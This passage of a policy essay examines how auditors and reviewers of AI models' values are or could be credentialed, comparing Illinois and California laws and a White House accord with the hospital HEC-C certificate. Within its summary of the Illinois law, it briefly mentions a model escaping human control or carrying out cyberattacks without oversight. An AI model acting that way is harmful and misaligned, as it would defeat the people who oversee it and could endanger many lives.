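California regulates who may do an audit but generally does not require companies to have one, except in special cases such as children's chatbots. Illinois does the reverse. Under SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, the largest developers must have an independent audit every year from January 2028 (DLA Piper, 2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the state unique in requiring this.

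The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, applies the audit duty to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" for the job. This includes "experience employing or contracting with individuals who possess technical expertise" in the safety of such models, so a firm could qualify by hiring people with that expertise. The Senate version's audit section creates no examination or register of approved auditors. The developer chooses its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other.

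The bill relies more on disclosure. The audit report must list the people who worked on it, describe their methods and any conflicts of interest, and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Journalists and rival auditors could notice if a developer hired a firm with no experience in AI safety.

The audit covers only whether the developer has written, published and followed a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. A chatbot that pressured thousands of families to accept their doctors'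 advice would fall outside this definition, even if many people thought its values were bad.

### The auditor in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord has four layers: each company will put controls on its models, have an internal team check them, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results.

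The accord calls for an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". The passage creating this role, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, sets no qualifications for it. The accord has no government-appointed auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to agree on standards, which could later cover auditors' qualifications.

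The companies also promise to monitor the "alignment" of their models, which usually means how well a system's behaviour matches the goals and values its developers intended. An auditor could therefore examine a model's values, but she would compare the model's behaviour with what the company intended and would not have to ask whether those intentions were right. The judges who set the HEC-C pass mark similarly take the answer key as given.

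### Does any of these schemes test moral competence?

Neither these laws nor the accord requires auditors to pass a test of moral judgment. California comes closest by requiring auditors to act with integrity, but that requirement concerns their conduct towards clients and the public. An auditor could refuse all bribes and disclose all conflicts of interest, and still have poor judgment about what a chatbot should say to the daughter.

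Leaving out moral judgment makes sense if an audit only checks facts, such as whether a company ran the safety tests it promised, but it is harder to defend when the standard is vague. Suppose a company's values require its chatbot to respect users' autonomy. The daughter asks about the ventilator, and the chatbot gives the doctors' reasons first and at greater length. Two auditors could agree about what the chatbot wrote but disagree about whether it passed, because one might see undue influence and the other a helpful summary of the medical facts. An auditor who chooses her own benchmarks, as California's verification organisations may do, makes such judgments before the testing starts.

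The table sorts the schemes by what they require or attest. The HEC-C is there for comparison.

| Scheme | Technical knowledge | Knowledge of rules | Skill in ethical analysis | Moral judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPP certificate | Basic | Yes | Little | No |
| IEEE CertifAIEd assessor | Some | Yes, mainly IEEE's criteria | Some, in applying the criteria | No |
| California registration (AB 1405) | The team must have what the audit needs, but no entry test | The team must have what the audit needs, but no entry test | Only if the audit needs it | No |
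| California verification organisation (SB 813) | Yes | Depends on criteria still to come | Not in the minimum criteria | No |
| Illinois auditor (SB 315) | Yes | Yes, auditing standards | No | No |
| White House accord auditor | None stated | None stated | None stated | No |
| HEC-C | Some clinical knowledge | Yes | Partly | No |

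## Which lessons carry over from hospitals to AI?

An AI company could copy the HEC-C's job survey, examination and pass mark to certify the people who review its models' values. The certificate's usefulness would depend on how closely reviewing AI values resembles advising on a patient's care. Most writers who compare the two fields ask whether AI companies should adopt medicine's principles, codes and committees, and few have asked about certification.

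### Medicine as a model

In *Three things digital ethics can learn from medical ethics* (2019), the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that technology companies should borrow codes of ethics, ethics committees and respect for autonomy from medicine. For centuries doctors had Hippocrates' advice to do no harm but no training in what it meant, until scandals and new machines forced medical ethics to develop in the 1970s. Véliz thinks Google's motto, "Don't be evil", gave engineers just as little help.

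Her committees would include a technical expert, an ethicist, a lawyer, a risk specialist and at least one member of the public. They would teach staff, write policy and advise on cases, and anyone, including users, could bring them a concern. Judging by hospitals, where the typical consultation service handles three cases a year, such a committee might sit idle. But it could be overwhelmed if users did come forward. If only one in 100,000 of a chatbot's 500 million users raised a concern each year, the committee would receive 5,000 cases a year. The busiest hospital service in the national survey handled 750.

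Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, doubts that medicine's approach will transfer. At least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI by then, and many of the principles resembled the four used in medicine. He argues that AI development lacks what allows medicine to put such principles into practice: a common aim, a long professional history, tested methods for turning principles into rules, and ways to punish people who break them. A doctor and a patient both want the patient to be well, even if they disagree about what that means, but a developer whose software scores insurance applicants works for the insurer, and the software may harm an applicant's interests.

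Mittelstadt also warns that agreement on a principle does not justify the rules people derive from it. Two companies could agree that a chatbot should respect autonomy and still write opposite rules for answering the daughter in the ventilator case.

*What do we teach to engineering students* (2024) replies that this objection to general principles is "old news" in bioethics, and that AI ethics has imported an impoverished version of the medical approach. Bioethicists make a principle usable by specifying it, which means narrowing its scope to a definite kind of case. "Respect autonomy" might become "do not press a patient to change a lawful decision about her own treatment." But the paper acknowledges that specification does not settle conflicts between principles. Having a method also does not mean that companies use it. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*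 (2022) describes a case study of three Finnish healthcare startups whose developers accepted transparency as a goal but did not formally pursue it.

Mittelstadt compares AI developers with doctors. Ethics consultants are a closer match for people who review AI values, and consultants lack much of what he credits to medicine. They need no licence, disagree about the goals of their work, and have no board to discipline them. This makes the HEC-C a more realistic precedent than a medical licence. But consultants work among licensed doctors, under malpractice law, with patients who can refuse treatment. These protections limit the harm a poor consultant can do, and a reviewer at an AI company works with few similar safeguards.

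In *Why Health Care Organizations Need Technology Ethics Committees*, the healthcare writer and chaplain Cossitt proposes a smaller step: committees modelled on clinical ethics committees that would assess technology inside health care organisations. This avoids most of Mittelstadt's objections, because the patients, doctors and laws are already in place.

### Consultants as a model for AI ethicists

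Cocchiaro and Morley (2024), in *Who is an AI Ethicist?*, make the most direct use of the hospital precedent. They start from the expertise of healthcare ethics consultants, note how that job differs from an AI ethicist's, and use the roles an AI ethicist should have in an organisation to work out what she should know. They want her to do research and teach as well as facilitate. They also think professional associations and certificates could make AI ethicists more credible, if the ethicists are independent enough to criticise their employers.

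Clark (2024), in a critical blog post titled *Good discussion paper on the Role and Expertise of AI Ethicists*, says the paper draws on LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements and lists ten areas of knowledge. Some suit the AI ethicist's job well, such as being able to read code without necessarily writing it. Others seem left over from the hospital list. The only item Clark gives under "employer's policies" is informed consent, which is central to a hospital's policies but only a small part of an AI company's.

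Clark objects that the paper overlooks people who simply call themselves AI ethicists. In his experience, many of them know little about ethics, law or the technology. He has no data on how common they are, but if he is right, the case for some public standard is stronger than the paper's evidence suggests.

Europe now has such a standard, though it is not a certificate. BSI's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026) sets out the knowledge, skills and attitudes the role requires, including a strong understanding of European values and fundamental rights. An examiner could test a candidate's knowledge of those rights much more easily than her attitudes.

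### Six points of comparison

None of these writers compares the two cases point by point, so the table and much of the reasoning below it are inferences from their arguments and the hospital evidence.

| Question | Hospital ethics consultation | Values of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Can the people affected refuse the advice? | Usually, if they know about it | They can ignore an answer, but may not know the rule behind it |
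| Do settled law and practice supply testable answers? | For many questions | For some, mainly about law and procedure |
| Is there an established job to study? | Yes | Partly |
| How many people does one decision reach? | One patient, family and care team | Possibly millions |
| Is the certifier independent of those who pay? | Partly | Harder to achieve, with a few large employers |
| Who authorises the decision? | Patients, surrogates and clinicians, and sometimes a court | The company, unless the law intervenes |

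Véliz points out that a doctor can act against an ethics committee's recommendation, though the doctor may face more serious consequences if things go wrong. The daughter can also reject the consultant's advice. A chatbot user can reject an answer too, but she cannot easily object to what it leaves out. If a rule stops the chatbot from mentioning that families can ask for a second opinion, she may never learn that anything was missing. Byrnes and Robinson (2024), in *Ethical aspects of utilising Artificial Intelligence in clinical settings*, raise a related problem about programs that issue guidance to clinical staff. To serve its intended purpose, the guidance would need so much authority that staff could no longer act as a safeguard when it was morally wrong.

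Fewer questions have testable answers in AI than in hospitals, but reviewers should know what data protection law and the company's own published rules require, and an exam could test that. This knowledge may go out of date. *AI Certification* (2021) notes that methods for making AI systems fair, safe and explainable are still being researched, so certificates in them can quickly become outdated. Five years, the term of the HEC-C, would probably be too long for an AI certificate.

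The job is also less settled in AI than in hospitals. ASBH could study thousands of people who already did consultations, and Felicia Cohn says in *Update on National Certification for Individuals Who Perform Ethics Consults* that the resulting content is "not based on any institution's process". By contrast, *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (2022) found that employers and applicants were unclear about what AI ethicists were for and what skills they needed. In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025), Ratti thinks the field has grown too fast to settle on its own questions and methods. The British trade association techUK reports that practitioners come from philosophy, computer science, law and social science, and have no structured career path.

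Researchers have started to fill this gap. Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues (2025) describe *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market* as the first large-scale analysis of the AI ethics and governance skills that employers want. But the study uses job advertisements, which show what employers ask for, and this may differ from what the work requires. Most AI ethicists also do not write or review the values of a leading model. The few people who do probably work at a handful of companies, so a role delineation study of them might mostly describe those companies' habits.

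If one consultant in a thousand gives bad advice about surrogates, most families will never meet him. A mistake in a model's rules can affect every user who asks the relevant question, on the same day and in the same way. But the company can correct the rule once for everybody, and it can afford far more scrutiny than a small hospital. The Commission defended multiple-choice testing partly because in-person assessment would cost volunteers too much. A company that spends billions on computing could pay for a week of practical tests, so an AI credential does not need to copy the HEC-C's compromise on format to save money.

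A certifier has more trouble staying independent when there are few employers. Thousands of hospitals use ethics consultants, so no single hospital has much influence over ASBH. If five companies paid for most AI reviewers to take an exam, the certifier could lose a fifth of its income by offending one of them. Véliz cites critics who blame industry representatives for weakening the "red lines" in the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI. She wants members of company committees to keep their jobs whatever they recommend, and suggests publicly funded committees above those committees. A certifier could also use public money, or charge every large developer a fixed levy so that no company could withdraw its share in protest.

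### Who gives a reviewer the right to decide?

According to *Atomist or Holist?* (2022), a procedure for testing whether moral judgments are valid would be difficult, and perhaps impossible, to develop. Even with a perfect test, a consultant with the top score would not have the authority to turn off a patient's ventilator. If she concluded that the hospital should turn it off, her score would give the patient's daughter, the doctors and perhaps a court an excellent reason to listen to her, but the decision would still be theirs.

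Even if a perfect test certified consultants, this distinction would still matter for many decisions, because people have an interest in making decisions about their own lives, including bad ones. The American Medical Association's 1847 code, which Véliz quotes, told patients to obey their doctors promptly and not let their own "crude opinions" interfere. Its current code lets a patient who can make decisions refuse any treatment, although doctors now know vastly more medicine. The distinction would matter much less for some other decisions. If a consultant who had passed a perfect test said that doctors were about to violate a patient's rights, the doctors would have no good excuse for carrying on, since they would be knowingly choosing the wrong answer.

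Competence still matters to authority. A patient loses the right to decide if he cannot understand the decision, and doctors have a say over treatment partly because of their training. So a society could reasonably require some competence of the people it authorises to set AI values, though competence alone would not give them that authority.

At present, the company that trains a model usually decides, within the law, because it has the right to design its own product and can be held responsible for the result. But this right is like a hospital owner's right to run a hospital, which doesn't include deciding whether a particular patient accepts surgery. Users could decide more for themselves if companies let them choose how directly a model gives moral opinions. That would work for the daughter's question, since another user could choose differently, but not when a user asks for help harming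 another user, who never agreed to the setting.

Legislatures have a better claim to set rules that bind everyone. But a law written in one country would not represent users elsewhere, and a majority might use it to make chatbots repeat its own moral views. A panel of randomly chosen citizens could hear from people on several sides, though somebody would have to decide which country's citizens to choose and what to ask them. People can also disagree about who should be a member. In 2019 Google dissolved an outside council on AI after nine days because people inside and outside the company objected to its membership, a dispute that a better examination would not have settled.

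Some proposals would give experts more power. A writer in Lawfare wants AI engineers to become a profession with something like a Hippocratic oath. Schneier, in *Licensing AI Engineers*, quotes a similar proposal to move control of system design from companies to engineers, and has mixed feelings about it. Licensed engineers might resist a reckless manager, which would be valuable. But knowing how to build a model doesn't give them a better claim than their employer has to decide how it should talk to the daughter.

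Véliz proposes letting company committees block grossly unethical projects, as university committees can. In the United States, research committees get that power from federal rules and their universities. Skill in ethics alone would not give it to them. An AI committee would likewise need a law, or at least a binding company rule, to give it this power. techUK finds no agreement on what authority teams responsible for AI ethics should have.

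In *Ethics facilitator*, Brom describes a more modest role for ethicists in public policy. In a dispute about importing chicken washed in chlorine, the ethicist sets out who is affected and which values are at stake so that others can debate the decision better, but does not resolve the disagreement. Brom does not claim that the ethicist is neutral, because describing the dispute requires interpreting it. The role suits a reviewer of AI values because it requires skill but no special right to decide.

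### Reviewing a model's guidance on assisted dying

Suppose a company asks a certified reviewer to assess its model's guidance on assisted dying. The guidance has four rules:

- Explain the law where the user lives.
- Describe palliative care and other alternatives.
- Send anyone who seems suicidal to a crisis service.
- Give no opinion on whether assisted dying is right, and neither encourage nor discourage a lawful request.

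A woman in Oregon is dying of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. She asks an AI model whether she should request life-ending drugs.

A credential could show that the reviewer knows the law. She should know that Oregon lets doctors prescribe lethal drugs to some terminally ill adults, that most American states do not, and that assisted dying differs legally from refusing a ventilator, which the woman could do in any state. If the model confused the two, the reviewer could report an error, and a lawyer could confirm it regardless of their own view of assisted dying.

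A credential could also certify some of her analytical skill. A good reviewer would notice that the last two rules conflict. A woman who asks for drugs to end her life may seem suicidal, and the model should then send her to a crisis service. But she may be making a lawful request, and then the model should not discourage her. The guidance does not explain how to tell the difference. Examiners could test this skill by asking candidates to find the problems in a set of flawed rules, though they would need to accept good criticisms that were not on their list.

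No credential could show that a reviewer is right about whether the model should stay neutral on assisted dying, because two reviewers could pass the same examination and still disagree. An opponent of assisted dying might object that a neutral model presents a grave wrong as an ordinary choice. A supporter might think that a dying woman who asks for an opinion deserves one. A disability advocate might want the model to warn her that people often underestimate how good life with a disability can be.

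Oregon's voters and legislators decided whether doctors may prescribe the drugs, the woman decides whether to ask, and her doctor decides whether to take part. Even if the reviewer is right, none of them authorised her to decide how the model should speak to everyone who raises the subject, including a healthy 19-year-old who claims to have ALS. Her report should therefore separate errors from choices. She should tell the company to correct the account of the law and resolve the conflict between the rules. She should also set out the main options on neutrality, with the best argument for each, and name the executive or body that must choose. Her list of options would still reflect her judgment about which ones were reasonable, as a hospital consultant's does.

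### Designing a credential

None of these writers has designed a credential for people who review AI values, so advice on how to design one is inferred from their arguments and from how the HEC-C has fared.

ASBH now describes the HEC-C more modestly than the programme's first website did, and an AI certifier should make similarly modest claims from the start. It could state on the certificate that the holder knows certain laws and standards and can find certain kinds of fault in written guidance, and that the certificate is not evidence of better moral judgment.

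Examiners should also publish the source of every kind of answer they mark as correct, such as a statute, the European standard or a company's published values. Critics could then criticize the source directly, and a user in Jakarta could see when the examiners had relied on European ideas of rights.

The credential should also allow for dissent. Mittelstadt thinks people should expect and welcome deep disagreements in AI ethics as a sign that they are taking the subject seriously. Examiners could set written questions and give marks for well-argued objections to the prevailing rule. A certified reviewer should be able to attach a signed dissent to a report without losing her job or certificate.

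People also need somewhere to complain. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that an ethics code had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation enforced it and made it part of its culture. He adds that engineers expelled from a professional body lose little if they can keep working without a licence. A certifier should therefore be able to suspend a certificate for hiding a conflict of interest or misstating the law, and should publish its decisions. A user who thinks the model should never discuss assisted dying is objecting to the rule itself, so she needs a way to complain to whoever approved it.

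Finally, the certifier should measure results from the start. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) describes a course that teaches people to identify ethical issues, match them to requirements, choose suitable measures and notice tensions. Its designers have piloted the course but do not yet know whether it helps participants deal with ethical issues in real AI systems. Reviewing AI guidance should be easier to study than hospital consultation. Researchers could give certified and uncertified reviewers the same guidance with ten planted faults, then count how many each group found. They could also test the corrected guidance in thousands of simulated conversations, whereas a hospital cannot rerun a family meeting. These studies would measure how well reviewers find faults, but could not show whose moral views were correct.

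Even a carefully worded certificate might give its holder unearned authority. *More Than 300 Clinical Ethicists Have Earned HEC-C Credential* reported in 2020 that some job postings already required the HEC-C. Claire Horner called this potentially "dangerous", because the examination sets only a minimum level of knowledge. An AI company would be even more tempted to overstate a certificate. It could advertise that certified ethicists had approved its model, and few users would ask what they were certified in.

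Supporters can reply that an imperfect standard is better than none. "If we waited to get it just right, we'd never start," Davis, who defends the HEC-C, told Relias Media. Without a credential, a company can choose reviewers because they are famous, cheap or likely to agree with it, and outsiders have no agreed standard to cite when they object. This is a good argument for a public standard, but a certificate is only one way to provide it. Companies could publish each reviewer's name, qualifications, fee and full report, including any dissent. For checking law and finding contradictions, a certificate would add useful evidence to that record. For the choice about neutrality, the public would learn more from the published reasons than from a reviewer's credential.
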